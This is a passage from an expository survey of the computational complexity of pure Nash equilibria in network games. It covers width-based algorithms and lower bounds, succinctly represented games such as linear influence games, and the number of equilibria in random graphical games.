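Lampis and Lu also improved the standard bound. The improvement is easiest to see on a *path decomposition*, a tree decomposition whose bags form a line. The *pathwidth*, pw, is the smallest width of such a decomposition.

Suppose we go through the bags from left to right, and v is a player in the current bag. Some of v's neighbours have already appeared, and the others are still to come. The standard method stores the choices of both kinds. Lampis and Lu store only the smaller part:

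1. While fewer than half of v's neighbours have appeared, store the choices of those who have.
2. When at least half have appeared, add one extra bag that contains v and all of v's neighbours, and test there whether v is best-responding.
3. After that, drop the neighbours who have already appeared and store the choices of those still to come.

In the third step, the algorithm lists and stores every possible combination of choices for players it has not reached yet. When one of these players appears, its choice must match the stored one. Each player switches from the first step to the third only once, because the number of its neighbours that have appeared never falls.

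Each player in the bag now brings along at most ⌊Δ/2⌋ others, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down. The extra bags do not add much because they expand only one player at a time. The largest bag therefore has at most

(⌊Δ/2⌋ + 1)(pw + 1) + ⌊Δ/2⌋

players. With pathwidth 10 and four neighbours per player, this is 3 × 11 + 2 = 35, compared with 5 × 11 = 55 for the standard method. The last term contributes at most a factor of α^(Δ/2), which is smaller than a payoff table. The running time is thus α^(⌊Δ/2+1⌋·pw) times a polynomial in the input size.

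Their third algorithm uses the *cutwidth*, ctw. When the players are placed in a line, some number of arcs pass over each gap between adjacent players, with mutual influence counted as two arcs. The cutwidth is the largest of these numbers, for the ordering that makes it as small as possible. At each gap, the algorithm stores the choice of every player who influences someone on the other side. There are at most ctw of these players, since each has at least one arc over the gap. To move past the next player, the algorithm adds that player's whole group, runs the test, and drops whoever no longer influences anyone across the new gap. The running time is α^ctw times a polynomial, with no Δ in the exponent.

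Which algorithm is best depends on the network. In the best-shot game on a long grid ten towns wide, with the towns ordered row by row, ten vertical edges and at most one horizontal edge pass over any gap between consecutive towns, so the cutwidth is at most 22. The bags have at most 22 + 4 + 1 = 27 players, fewer than the 35 from the pathwidth method. But on a star with many spokes, the pathwidth is 1 while the cutwidth grows with the number of spokes.

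### What branching costs

Where a tree decomposition branches, a player's neighbours can lie in three directions instead of two. Suppose each player in the bag where two branches meet has a third of their neighbours down each branch and a third above. The algorithm stores one third of each player's neighbours as it comes up each branch, so at the meeting point it has to hold two thirds of the neighbours of every player in the bag. It can then switch the players one at a time to the third that lies above.

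Lampis and Lu set the switching point at a third of the neighbours instead of half. A player may then reach this point on two separate branches, but switching on both would create two large bags, and the bags between them might lack some of the neighbours, which a tree decomposition does not allow. So they switch on only one branch and keep storing the neighbours who have appeared on the other. At least a third of the neighbours are on the chosen branch, so at most two thirds are on the other. The running time is α^(⌊2Δ/3+1⌋·tw) times a polynomial.

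The table shows the number by which each method multiplies the width in the exponent.

| Δ | Standard, Δ + 1 | Treewidth, ⌊2Δ/3 + 1⌋ | Pathwidth, ⌊Δ/2 + 1⌋ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 |

With two strategies per player, Δ = 3 and width 10, the leading terms are 2⁴⁰ for the standard method, 2³⁰ for treewidth and 2²⁰ for pathwidth, or roughly a trillion, a billion and a million. If we include the smaller terms, the largest bags have 44, 35 and 23 players.

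This comparison slightly disadvantages the treewidth method because it assumes that both widths are 10. A network's pathwidth is never smaller than its treewidth and can be much larger. For example, a complete binary tree has treewidth 1, but its pathwidth is about half its height.

### The square of a network

All three algorithms solve the constraint problem on the primal graph, which is the square of the network when all influence is mutual, so their speed depends on how wide that graph is. Lampis and Lu's main theorem states that for any network with at most Δ neighbours per player,

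treewidth of the square ≤ ⌊2Δ/3 + 1⌋·tw + 2⌊2Δ/3⌋,

pathwidth of the square ≤ ⌊Δ/2 + 1⌋·pw + 2⌊Δ/2⌋.

The same bounds hold for the primal graph of a network with one-way influence, where Δ is the largest in-degree, so the number of others a player influences does not count toward Δ. The theorem also gives a polynomial-time method for constructing the decompositions.

The cost must depend to some extent on both the width and the degree. The mutual star shows that a small width is not enough, and *Neighborhood-Aware Graph Labeling Problem* (2026) points out that a small degree is not enough either. In some *expander* graphs, every vertex has only a few neighbours but the treewidth grows in proportion to the number of vertices, and the square's treewidth is at least as large as the graph's.

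The older bound on the width of the square came from enlarging the bags as in the standard method. *Improved (In-)Approximability Bounds for d-Scattered Set* (2019), which Lampis co-authored, used the same kind of argument. Squaring a star multiplies its treewidth by the number of spokes, but this does not show that the older bound is the best possible. A star has treewidth 1, so it cannot distinguish a bound of Δ·tw from one of (2Δ/3)·tw plus a multiple of Δ. The difference appears only when both the width and the degree are large.

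Lampis and Lu construct such networks to show that the fractions ½ and ⅔ are the best possible. For pathwidth, they arrange the vertices in rows and divide each row into blocks of k. The first vertex in each block, the *pivot*, is joined to the rest of its block and to the corresponding vertices in the next row. A path decomposition can go down the rows with bags that hold little more than the pivots, but in the square the vertices form a complete grid. With k = 2 and 100 blocks per row, Δ is 3, the pathwidth is at most 101, and the square's pathwidth is at least 200. The theorem's upper bound is 2 × 101 + 2 = 204.

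For treewidth, the construction joins three of these grids along a shared row. The resulting graph has Δ = 3k and treewidth at most p + 1, and its square has treewidth at least 2kp − 1, so the multiplier is close to 2Δ/3. The match is less exact here because the theorem allows a multiplier of 2Δ/3 + 1. At Δ = 6, the theorem allows 5 and the construction reaches about 4, but the difference matters less as Δ grows.

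These examples limit how fast an algorithm can be if it squares the network and then solves the constraint problem in the usual way. A different kind of algorithm could in principle be faster.

### Matching lower bounds

Lampis and Lu argue that no algorithm is much faster, using a hypothesis from *The Primal Pathwidth SETH* (Lampis, 2024). The primal graph of a 3-SAT formula joins two variables if they share a clause. Given a path decomposition of this graph of width pw, the standard method takes time 2^pw times a polynomial to decide whether the formula is satisfiable. The *primal pathwidth SETH*, or pw-SETH, is the hypothesis that no algorithm can replace the 2 with a smaller constant.

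Lampis showed that this is equivalent to similar statements about many other problems. Any one of the following would refute the pw-SETH, and so would make all the others possible:

- colouring a graph with three colours in time (3 − ε)^pw times a polynomial;
- finding a smallest *dominating set*, a set of vertices such that every other vertex has a neighbour in it, in the same time;
- finding a short word that k automata with n states each all accept, in time n^((1−ε)k).

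Lampis and Lu show that, for every odd Δ ≥ 3 and every number of strategies α, an algorithm for pure equilibria that runs in time (α − ε)^(⌊Δ/2+1⌋·pw) times a polynomial, for some ε > 0, exists if and only if the pw-SETH is false. If it is false, the algorithm can use the faster method on the squared network. The same equivalence holds for cutwidth, with running time (α − ε)^ctw times a polynomial.

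The proof for Δ = 3 turns a constraint problem of width pw into a game of about half that width. Each bag of the constraint problem's decomposition becomes a row of players, one for each variable in the bag, whose strategies are the variable's values. Checkers with pennies pairs enforce the constraints. The difficulty is making the players for the same variable agree from row to row. Comparing each player directly with its next copy would force some bag of the game's decomposition to hold a whole row, so the width would not be halved.

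The construction instead puts the variables of each row in pairs and makes one player in each pair the pivot. The pivot's payoff depends on three other players: its partner, the partner's copy in the next row, and the pivot's own copy there. The pivot wants to match its own copy if the partner's two copies agree, and to differ from it if they disagree. A pennies pair rules out every equilibrium in which the pivot and its next copy differ. Both variables therefore keep their values from one row to the next in equilibrium, although only the pivot checks this. Each bag of a path decomposition needs to hold only the pivots, which are half of the row, plus a few other players.

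The game's pathwidth is at most pw/2 + 7. An algorithm that solved the game in time α^((1−ε)·2·(pw/2+7)) would solve the original problem in time α^((1−ε)·pw) times a constant, which the pw-SETH rules out. For larger odd Δ, each pivot handles (Δ + 1)/2 variables.

When Δ is even, this construction leaves one possible neighbour unused, and the upper and lower bounds do not meet. For Δ = 4, the best multiplier of the pathwidth is at least 2, which is already needed for Δ = 3, and at most 3.

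The gap is larger for treewidth. Every path decomposition is also a tree decomposition, so the lower bound of about Δ/2 carries over, but the best known algorithm has about 2Δ/3. At Δ = 3, width 10 and two strategies, the exponential factor in the best possible running time could be anywhere from 2²⁰ to 2³⁰. Lampis and Lu note that very few problems take longer to solve in terms of treewidth than of pathwidth. They suspect, but have not proved, that this is one of them, because their bounds for squares differ in the same way.

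### How much the lower bounds are worth now

Lampis presented the pw-SETH as a safer alternative to SETH, which implies it. Since SETH is false, that implication is no longer a reason to believe the pw-SETH. The new satisfiability algorithms do not refute it, because they save time relative to the number of variables, not the pathwidth. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) gives a running time for 3-SAT whose exponent is proportional to n·log log n/√(log n). For a formula with n variables and pathwidth √n, the standard method needs an exponent of only √n, which is far smaller for large n. To refute the pw-SETH, an algorithm would have to beat the standard method on these formulas too.

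Lampis also derived the pw-SETH from the Set Cover Conjecture, which has no known relation to SETH. The equivalence itself is more convincing evidence, because anyone who found a faster algorithm for pure equilibria would also have improved the standard methods for three-colouring and dominating sets, which researchers have studied for much longer. This gives some reason to expect that the exponents are right, though the events of October 2026 are a reason for caution about such arguments.

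*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) proposes a different basis for lower bounds, the *Satisfiability Hypothesis* of Stearns and Hunt (1990), under which satisfiability for formulas of length L cannot be solved in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any constant ε > 0. The hypothesis implies that the exponent in the running time must grow almost in proportion to the width, though it is too coarse to distinguish 2²⁰ from 2³⁰. A formula of length L becomes a game with at most a constant times L players, and the treewidth is no larger than the number of players, so an exponent of tw^(1−ε) would contradict the hypothesis.

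### Counting at the same cost

Lampis and Lu's exponents also hold for counting. Their algorithms build an ordinary tree decomposition of the primal graph, and the counting recursion works on any such decomposition, using tables with the same number of entries. Listing the choices of future neighbours in advance does not count any profile twice, because each profile gives exactly one combination of choices in every bag and these combinations always agree.

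The lower bounds also apply to counting equilibria, because counting them determines whether one exists. If the pw-SETH is true, no algorithm can count equilibria in time (α − ε)^(⌊Δ/2+1⌋·pw) for any odd Δ ≥ 3, so finding and counting have the same best possible exponent in terms of pathwidth for odd Δ. Counting is also W[1]-hard when parameterized by treewidth.

When we count equilibria, the width in these exponents is always that of the whole network. Deleting players who influence no one else can lower it only when we are deciding whether an equilibrium exists.

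### Treewidth that grows like log n

The exponents also determine the power of n in Daskalakis's result that games with treewidth O(log n) can be solved in polynomial time if α and Δ are bounded. If the treewidth is at most c·log₂ n, then α^(m·c·log₂ n) = n^(m·c·log₂ α), where m is the multiplier from the table above. With two strategies, Δ = 3 and c = 1, the standard method gives about n⁴ and Lampis and Lu's gives n³.

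These figures assume an optimal decomposition. The approximation Daskalakis used can produce one 3.67 times as wide, which would increase the cost from n⁴ to about n^14.7. Even n³ is impractical for very large games, since a game with a million players would need about 10¹⁸ steps.

This is consistent with Jiang and Safari's criterion of bounded treewidth, because their theorem allows any number of strategies. If α = n, a treewidth of log₂ n gives an exponent of about log₂ n, and n^(log₂ n) is not polynomial. Games with two strategies per player on the same networks can be solved in polynomial time.

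The bound on neighbours is necessary too. The thesis claimed to remove it, but the reduction from multicoloured clique shows that this is not possible if FPT ≠ W[1]. Suppose an algorithm could solve every two-strategy game with treewidth at most log₂ n in polynomial time. There are two cases:

- If 3k² ≤ log₂ n, build the game for k groups of n vertices and add players with constant payoffs until there are at least n players. The treewidth is small enough, so the algorithm finds the clique in polynomial time.
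- If 3k² > log₂ n, then n < 2^(3k²), and trying all nᵏ choices takes fewer than 2^(3k³) attempts, a number that depends only on k.

Together, the two cases would make the clique problem fixed-parameter tractable. Daskalakis shows that the game is easy without a separate bound on neighbours if the number of strategies is bounded and the primal graph, not just the network, has treewidth of order log n. This treewidth already limits each player to order log n neighbours, because a player and its neighbours must all fit into one bag.

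Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, the treewidth can grow hardly any faster than log n if the problem is to stay solvable in polynomial time. Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm could decide whether a pure equilibrium exists in two-strategy games with at most three neighbours per player whenever the treewidth is at most (log n)^(1+δ), for some δ > 0. We could turn a formula of length L into such a game with order L players, then add players with constant payoffs until log n is of order L^(1/(1+δ)). The treewidth would then be within the limit, and the algorithm would take time 2^(c·L^(1/(1+δ))), for some constant c, to decide whether the formula can be satisfied, which the hypothesis rules out. This argument combines the 3-SAT reduction with the new hypothesis and is not a published theorem.

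## What changes when payoffs are given by a formula?

Each extra neighbour with two strategies doubles the length of a player's payoff table, but many players' payoffs can be described by a much shorter rule. One line is enough to describe a person who buys a phone once at least half of their 60 friends have one, while the corresponding table has 2⁶¹ entries, about 2 × 10¹⁸. The algorithms described so far take polynomial time in the size of the tables. If the input contains only the rule, a polynomial-time algorithm must run in time polynomial in this much shorter input, and some problems that are easy for tables become hard even when the network is a star.

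### Any rule a computer can evaluate

Gottlob and colleagues say that a game is in *general form* if a polynomial-time procedure computes each payoff. In this form, a single player can check a whole logical formula. Their proof uses one player for each variable, who chooses true or false and always gets the same payoff, and two further players, T and H. T's payoff depends on everyone, and H's depends only on T:

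- If the variable players' choices make the formula true, T does best by playing "satisfied", whatever H does, and H has one best response to that.
- If the choices make the formula false, T and H play matching pennies.

The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium for each satisfying assignment. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete, and counting the equilibria is #P-complete. Yet the network is a star with T at the centre, and its hypergraph is acyclic because T's group contains every player.

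This does not contradict the join-tree algorithm, which is fast relative to the size of the payoff tables. With 100 variables, T's table would have 2¹⁰² entries, and filling it in would already require an exhaustive search, evaluating the formula on every assignment.

Deciding whether a strong equilibrium exists also becomes harder. On trees with payoff tables, this is NP-complete. In general form, even on acyclic networks, it is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class believed to be larger than NP. Problems in this class ask whether some choice works against every possible reply. Here, the question is whether there is a profile from which no group of players can all gain by switching together.

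To make games in general form easy, Gottlob and colleagues combine two restrictions. One is bounded hypertree width. The other is a *small neighbourhood*, which they measure by the *intricacy* of the game,

i = Δ·log α / log L,

where L is the length of the game's description. A player's neighbours have at most α^Δ = Lⁱ combinations of choices. If i stays below a constant, an algorithm can write out all the tables in polynomial time and then find an equilibrium as before. The equilibria can be counted in the same way. With two strategies and a description of about a million symbols, 20 neighbours give an intricacy of 1, and 60 neighbours give 3.

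The number of strategies appears in the formula because one player with 1,024 strategies can replace ten players with two strategies each. Merging players reduces the number of neighbours but does not make the game simpler.

Neither restriction is enough alone. The star above has hypertree width 1, and the 3-SAT games with three neighbours per player have small neighbourhoods, but both kinds of game are hard.

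### Weights and a threshold

T's rule can be any formula at all, which is more freedom than most models need. Irfan and Ortiz (2018), in *On Influence, Stable Behavior, and the Most Influential Individuals in Networks*, study a much narrower rule, with votes in the US Senate and Supreme Court among their applications. In a *linear influence game*, every player chooses 0 or 1, player j has a weight wⱼᵢ on player i, and i has a threshold bᵢ. The payoff is

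uᵢ = xᵢ·(Σⱼ wⱼᵢxⱼ − bᵢ).

Player i's best response is 1 if the weights of the neighbours playing 1 add up to more than bᵢ, and 0 if they add up to less. If the sum equals bᵢ, both strategies are best responses. Weights can be negative, and the weight from j to i can differ from the weight from i to j. The paper defines the game with the strategies −1 and 1, and shows that rescaling the weights and thresholds converts one version into the other without changing the network or the equilibria.

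The best-shot game fits this form, with weight −1 from every neighbour and threshold −½. If no neighbour provides, the sum is 0, which is above the threshold, so the player provides. A single providing neighbour brings the sum below the threshold, so the player does not provide.

A weighted threshold rule describes a player with d neighbours using d + 1 numbers instead of a table of 2^(d+1) payoffs, but it cannot express every preference. For example, no weights and threshold describe a player who wants to play 1 exactly when two neighbours choose different actions.

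Linear influence games have the same sets of pure equilibria as *polymatrix games* with two strategies. In a polymatrix game, a player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour, using the same strategy in all of them, and adds up the payoffs. The player's choice depends on how much better 1 is than 0, which is the sum of separate contributions from each neighbour. The weight wⱼᵢ is the contribution when j plays 1 minus the contribution when j plays 0. In the game of the two drivers, if 1 stands for left, then left is better than right by 2 when the other driver chooses left, and worse by 1 when the other chooses right. The weight is therefore 2 − (−1) = 3 and the threshold is 1.

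Deciding whether a linear influence game has an equilibrium is NP-complete. Irfan and Ortiz again reduce from 3-SAT, with a player for each variable and each clause, but without matching-pennies pairs. A clause player sums its variables with weight 1, or −1 for those the clause negates. For "x or y or not z", a threshold of −½ works because the sum is below it only when x = y = 0 and z = 1. The weights from clause players to variable players have the opposite signs, and each variable player's threshold is the sum of its incoming weights.

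If every clause player plays 1, the variable players are exactly at their thresholds and have no reason to switch. If a clause is false and its player plays 0, each of its variables has the wrong value for that clause. The missing weight pushes each of those variable players towards the other value, as does any other false clause containing the same variable. So the equilibria correspond one to one with the satisfying assignments, which makes counting them #P-complete.

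The network in this proof is bipartite, with variables on one side and clauses on the other. If each variable occurs in at most three clauses, no player has more than three neighbours, so the games stay hard when the payoffs are written out as tables. The hardness comes from the cycles in the network, not from the short formulas for the payoffs.

### Where influence games are easy

Three special cases have simpler structure:

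- **No negative weights.** As in the two-colour games above, starting with everyone playing 0 and letting players switch to 1 whenever they strictly gain leads to an equilibrium, here after at most n rounds. Starting from everyone playing 1 also leads to an equilibrium, and every other equilibrium lies between the two. If they are the same, there is only one.
- **Symmetric weights.** If wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ for every pair, let Φ be the total weight between players who both play 1, minus the sum of those players' thresholds. When a player switches, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. A profile with the highest Φ is therefore an equilibrium. In the best-shot game, Φ is half the number of providers minus the number of edges between providers.
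- **Indiscriminate influence.** If each player has the same weight on everybody else, and all these weights have the same sign, a similar function proves that an equilibrium exists, even if different players have different weights.

A function like Φ is called a *potential*. It guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but finding one can still take a very long time, as in the coordination games below.

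On trees, Irfan and Ortiz find an equilibrium, or show that there is none, in time proportional to n·d, where d is the largest number of neighbours any player has. The join-tree algorithm would need tables of size exponential in d. Irfan and Ortiz's algorithm also works from the leaves to the root, but it does not list the combinations of strategies that a player's children could play. When it tests whether a player can play 1, each child either has only one possible strategy or can play either. If a child can play either, the algorithm picks the strategy that favours 1 the most. It can do this for each child separately because the children's influences add up. If 1 is still not a best response, no combination of the children's possible strategies will make it one.

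### Counting on a star

This shortcut finds one suitable combination, but counting requires all of them. Irfan and Ortiz prove that counting the equilibria of a linear influence game is #P-complete even when the graph is a star. They start from the *knapsack* counting problem, in which we are given items with whole-number weights a₁, …, aₙ and a capacity W, and must count the selections of items that weigh at most W in total.

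The game has a centre and one spoke for each item. Every spoke has threshold 1 and receives weight 1 from the centre. Spoke i has weight −aᵢ on the centre, whose threshold is −W. In equilibrium, the centre must play 1. If it played 0, every spoke would be below its threshold and play 0, and the centre would then prefer 1, because 0 is more than −W. When the centre plays 1, every spoke is exactly at its threshold and can play either strategy. The centre is content if

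a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ W,

so the equilibria are exactly the selections that fit into the knapsack. With weights 2, 3 and 4 and capacity 5, there are five: nothing, each item alone, and the items of weight 2 and 3 together.

The same star is easy if the input contains the centre's payoff table, because the table has a row for every selection of items and the counting recursion goes through the rows only once. For 50 items with ten-digit weights, the formula takes a few hundred digits, whereas the table has 2⁵¹ entries, about 2 × 10¹⁵.

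The difficulty also depends on the weights being long numbers. As with the subset sum problem, counting is easy if the weights are small whole numbers, because an algorithm can keep a separate count for each possible total. The same method works on trees, where it quickly counts the equilibria for any rule that depends only on how many neighbours play 1.

In these games, it is also NP-complete to decide whether some equilibrium has at least k players playing 1, or has a given group of players all playing 1. Deciding whether exactly one equilibrium has that group playing 1 is complete for co-NP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have evidence that is quick to check. Irfan and Ortiz ask this last question because they define a most influential group as a smallest group whose choices leave the desired equilibrium as the only possible one.

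### Public goods with other rules

The best-shot game is one of many *binary public goods games*, in which each player either provides a good or does not. If all players follow the same rule, we can write it as a pattern that lists a player's best responses to 0, 1, 2, … providing neighbours. The best-shot pattern is 1, 0, 0, …, where 1 means providing. If the pattern starts with 0, nobody providing is an equilibrium, and the remaining question is whether there is any other.

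Gilboa and Nisan proved in 2022 that this question is NP-complete for some simple patterns and gave a polynomial-time algorithm for another. According to *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* (Deligkas, Gutin and colleagues, 2025), two papers from 2023 extended the hardness result to every finite non-monotone pattern. In these patterns, players provide at only finitely many counts and, at some point, one more providing neighbour makes a player start to provide. The 2025 paper also cites work from 2020 showing that a related binary game is NP-hard in general but easy on networks of bounded treewidth.

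Deligkas and colleagues add a limit on sharing to the directed best-shot game. A provider can share with at most k of the players their arcs lead to, as when a streaming account allows a limited number of guests. A strategy therefore includes a list of chosen beneficiaries. With 40 outgoing arcs and k = 20, a player has about 138 billion possible lists of 20 beneficiaries, so writing out payoff tables is infeasible even before counting the neighbours' strategies.

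If k = 1, deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-complete in general, but takes polynomial time if the network is *strongly connected*, meaning that every player can reach every other along the arcs. In an equilibrium on a strongly connected network, the players form separate groups, each with one player who does not provide and one or more who share with that player. Such a division exists exactly when the network contains a strongly connected part with an even number of players. A ring of four therefore has an equilibrium, while a ring of three does not. For every k ≥ 2, the problem is NP-complete even on strongly connected networks. On undirected networks, an equilibrium always exists and is easy to find, whatever the limit.

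### Coordination games

In a *network coordination game*, each edge is a two-player game in which both players get the same payoff. The potential is the sum of these payoffs, counted once per edge. When a player gains by switching strategies, the potential rises by the same amount, so players who keep making such switches one at a time must eventually reach an equilibrium.

The number of switches can be very large. If the payoffs are whole numbers and the potential can vary by at most W, there are at most W switches, but W can be exponential in the number of digits in the input. Finding an equilibrium, by switches or any other method, is complete for *PLS*, the class of problems that ask for a solution no small change can improve. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PLS-complete problem.

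Ishizuka and Kamiyama (2022), in *On Finding Pure Nash Equilibria of Discrete Preference Games*, credit Cai and Daskalakis with proving that this holds even with two strategies and at most five neighbours per player. Payoff tables for such players have at most 64 entries, so writing the game out as tables does not help. In the special case where players want to differ from their neighbours, the problem is easy if everyone has three neighbours. Ishizuka and Kamiyama list the four-neighbour case as open.

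In a *discrete preference game*, each player has a favourite strategy, and a player's payoff falls with the distance from their strategy to that favourite and to the neighbours' strategies, under some measure of distance between strategies. Finding an equilibrium is PLS-complete with at most seven neighbours per player. It is easy if the treewidth is of order log n, or if the distances between strategies are distances on a tree. If all different strategies are equally far apart, and the relative weight of the two kinds of distance is fixed, players reach an equilibrium after at most order n² switches of strategy.

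Ishizuka and Kamiyama add a case on grids, whose treewidth can be large. Suppose a strategy has two parts, such as a phone and a messaging app, and the distance between two strategies is the sum of the distances between their parts. If players in the same row have the same favourite phone, and players in the same column have the same favourite app, the game splits into one game on a path of rows and another on a path of columns. Each player takes the phone chosen for their row and the app chosen for their column. The result is an equilibrium because neighbours in the same row have the same phone, which gives each player more reason to keep it.

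### Payoffs that depend only on numbers

Another way to shorten a payoff table is to let payoffs depend only on how many neighbours choose each strategy, not on which ones do. Brandt and colleagues distinguish four versions. The table shows the versions in which deciding whether a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium exists is already NP-complete with two strategies per player.

| Version | Whose choices a player counts | Same payoff function for everyone | NP-complete with |
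|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | neighbours' | no | 2 neighbours, 2 payoff values |
| Symmetric | neighbours' | yes | 2 neighbours, 2 payoff values |
| Self-anonymous | neighbours' and their own, together | no | 2 neighbours, 2 payoff values |
| Self-symmetric | neighbours' and their own, together | yes | 2 neighbours, 3 payoff values; or 4 neighbours, 2 payoff values |

These neighbourhoods are so small that the payoff tables are short, so the description is not what makes the problem hard. Self-symmetric games with two payoff values and at most three neighbours can be solved in polynomial time. In one example, each player in a region produces one of two complementary goods and is happy if both are available within their group. This game has an equilibrium exactly when every player can reach a directed cycle of even length by following the arcs back to the players they depend on. Whether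 such cycles could be found in polynomial time was an open problem until 1999. When each player has two neighbours, the smallest such game without an equilibrium has seven players, whose groups are the lines of the Fano plane, an arrangement of seven points and seven lines with three points on each line.

Symmetry can make pure equilibria harder to compute than mixed ones, the reverse of the usual order. Symmetric games with a fixed number of strategies always have a mixed equilibrium in which every player randomises in the same way, and an algorithm can find one in polynomial time, but deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete.

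Brandt and colleagues conclude that counting pure equilibria is #P-hard in the hard cases, because equilibria match the satisfying assignments of a circuit one to one. This match does not quite hold for symmetric games. Each input of the circuit belongs to a trio in which exactly two players play 1, so a true input fits two equilibria of its trio and a false input fits one. The proof can be repaired by giving each of the n variables a second input that the circuit forces to be its opposite. Every satisfying assignment then corresponds to exactly 2ⁿ equilibria, so counting them is still #P-hard.

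### Choosing where to live

In Schelling's models of segregation, from around 1970, people move if too few of their neighbours are of their own type. *Schelling Models with Localized Social Influence* (Chan, Irfan and Than, 2020) lets several people share a location. A player's payoff is the sum of the weights of the friends and enemies who chose the same location, plus the player's preference for the location and an effect from people in adjacent locations.

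With two locations, enough room for everyone and no effect from adjacent locations, this is a linear influence game. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is therefore NP-complete on bipartite networks, and counting equilibria is #P-complete on a star. On trees with two locations, Chan and colleagues use Irfan and Ortiz's method to find an equilibrium in time proportional to n·Δ if the effects from adjacent locations are additive.

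They point out that the method fails with three locations. A child who is not at the player's own location can be at either of the other two, and the algorithm has to keep both from becoming too attractive. A short argument that is not in their paper shows that a fast method is unlikely to exist even on a star. Spoke i has weight aᵢ on the centre, is indifferent between locations 2 and 3, and dislikes location 1. Let S be the sum of the aᵢ. The centre has a preference of S/2 + S for location 1 and none for locations 2 and 3. One extra spoke always wants to be where the centre is, and has weight −S on the centre.

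At location 2 or 3, the centre gets at most S − S = 0, so it prefers to move to location 1, where it gets S/2. It stays there only if the spokes at location 2 and those at location 3 each have a total weight of at most S/2. An equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the numbers aᵢ can be split into two groups with equal sums. Deciding whether they can is the *partition* problem, which is NP-complete. For example, the game has an equilibrium with weights 1, 2 and 3, but not with weights 1, 1 and 3.

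## How many equilibria does a typical network game have?

The number of pure equilibria varies widely between games, from none in matching pennies to about 1.6 × 10¹² in the best-shot game on a ring of 100 towns. To find out what is typical, researchers fix the network and draw the payoffs at random. In a *random graphical game*, every entry of every payoff table is an independent draw from a continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution on [0, 1]. Ties then have probability zero and only the ranking of payoffs matters, so the draw amounts to giving each player a uniformly random best response to each combination of the neighbours' choices.

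### One equilibrium on average

In any given profile, each player is best-responding with probability 1/α. The players' tables are independent, so the profile is an equilibrium with probability α⁻ⁿ. There are αⁿ profiles, so the expected number of equilibria is αⁿ · α⁻ⁿ = 1. The calculation doesn't depend on the network, so the average is exactly one on a path, on a complete network and on a network with one-way influence.

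Mori and Mochizuki (2017), in *Expected Number of Fixed Points in Boolean Networks with Arbitrary Topology*, proved a more general version of this result. A *Boolean network* consists of units that are on or off, each with a rule for its next state. A fixed point is a state in which no unit changes, and it corresponds to an equilibrium of a two-strategy game without ties. The average number of fixed points is still one when the rules are not uniformly random, provided that a neutrality condition holds on a set of arcs that includes at least one arc from every directed cycle. The average rises if positive feedback predominates in a cycle.

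### What the average hides

Suppose two players influence each other and have two strategies each. Each player's best response follows one of four equally likely rules: always 0, always 1, copy the other, or do the opposite. In 2 of the 16 combinations, one player copies and the other does the opposite. This is matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium. In another 2, both copy or both do the opposite, and there are two pure equilibria. The other 12 combinations have one each.

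In a network of fifty separate pairs, an equilibrium exists only if no pair plays matching pennies, which has probability (7/8)⁵⁰, or about 0.13%. The average number of equilibria is still one, because the few games with an equilibrium have about 790 on average.

In a star, by contrast, every spoke has one best response once the centre has chosen. If there are many spokes, the centre's two strategies almost certainly lead to different spoke choices. Each strategy then gives an equilibrium with probability ½, independently of the other, so at least one equilibrium exists with probability 75%. With α strategies, the probability is 1 − (1 − 1/α)^α. This is a special case of a 2007 theorem by Dilkina, Gomes and Sabharwal, which Ismaili, Bampis and colleagues (2014) restate in *How the Number of Strategies Impacts the Likelihood of Equilibria*.

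| Network, two strategies per player | No equilibrium | Exactly one | More than one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No directed cycles | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| One pair | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Star with very many spokes | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Complete network, very many players | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% |
| Fifty separate pairs | 99.87% | under 0.0001% | 0.13% |

### Pairs that rule out every equilibrium

Two neighbours can play matching pennies even if they have other neighbours. Suppose A and B are adjacent players on a long ring, and their other neighbours are X and Y respectively. If A wants to match B whatever X does, and B wants to differ from A whatever Y does, the whole game has no pure-strategy equilibrium. Anyone can verify this from A's and B's payoff tables alone, so the pair is a *certificate* of non-existence.

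A's neighbours have four combinations of choices, and A's required response to each has probability ½, so A has the required table with probability 1/16, as does B. The two roles can be swapped, so the pair is a certificate with probability 2/256 = 1/128. A ring of 1,000 players contains 500 non-overlapping pairs, and an equilibrium can exist only if none of them is a certificate, so the probability of an equilibrium is at most (127/128)⁵⁰⁰, or about 2%.

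Daskalakis, Dimakis and Mossel (2011), in *Connectivity and Equilibrium in Random Games*, turned this into a theorem for games with two strategies. Suppose the network has m edges that share no players, and both ends of each have at most d neighbours. Then an equilibrium exists with probability at most

(1 − (1/4)^(2^d))^m.

Ismaili and colleagues found a small flaw in the original proof and published this corrected form of the bound. If d is fixed and m grows in proportion to the number of players, as on rings and grids, the probability is exponentially small in the number of players.

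Deciding whether a graphical game has a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium is NP-complete, so in general there should not be short proofs that a game has none. But large random games with few neighbours per player almost always have a short proof that no equilibrium exists, and an algorithm can find one by checking each edge in turn.

The bound is very loose unless d is small. On a grid, where d is 4, it becomes useful only beyond several billion players. In small networks, conflicts among more than two players must account for most of the games without an equilibrium. In a binary tree of 63 players, a conflicting pair that rules out an equilibrium occurs in at most about 6% of games, yet Ismaili and colleagues found an equilibrium in only 4% of their 200 random games.

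### The double transition

Daskalakis and colleagues also let the network be random, linking each pair of players independently with the same probability. Let D be the average number of neighbours. For two strategies and a large number of players n, they prove three results:

- If D is at most c/n for a constant c, an equilibrium exists with at least a constant probability. There are then about c/2 links in the whole network, almost certainly all separate, and each is a game of matching pennies with probability 1/8. The probability that none is tends to e^(−c/16) when D equals c/n.
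- If D is much larger than 1/n but below ½·ln n by a margin that grows without limit, the probability of an equilibrium tends to 0.
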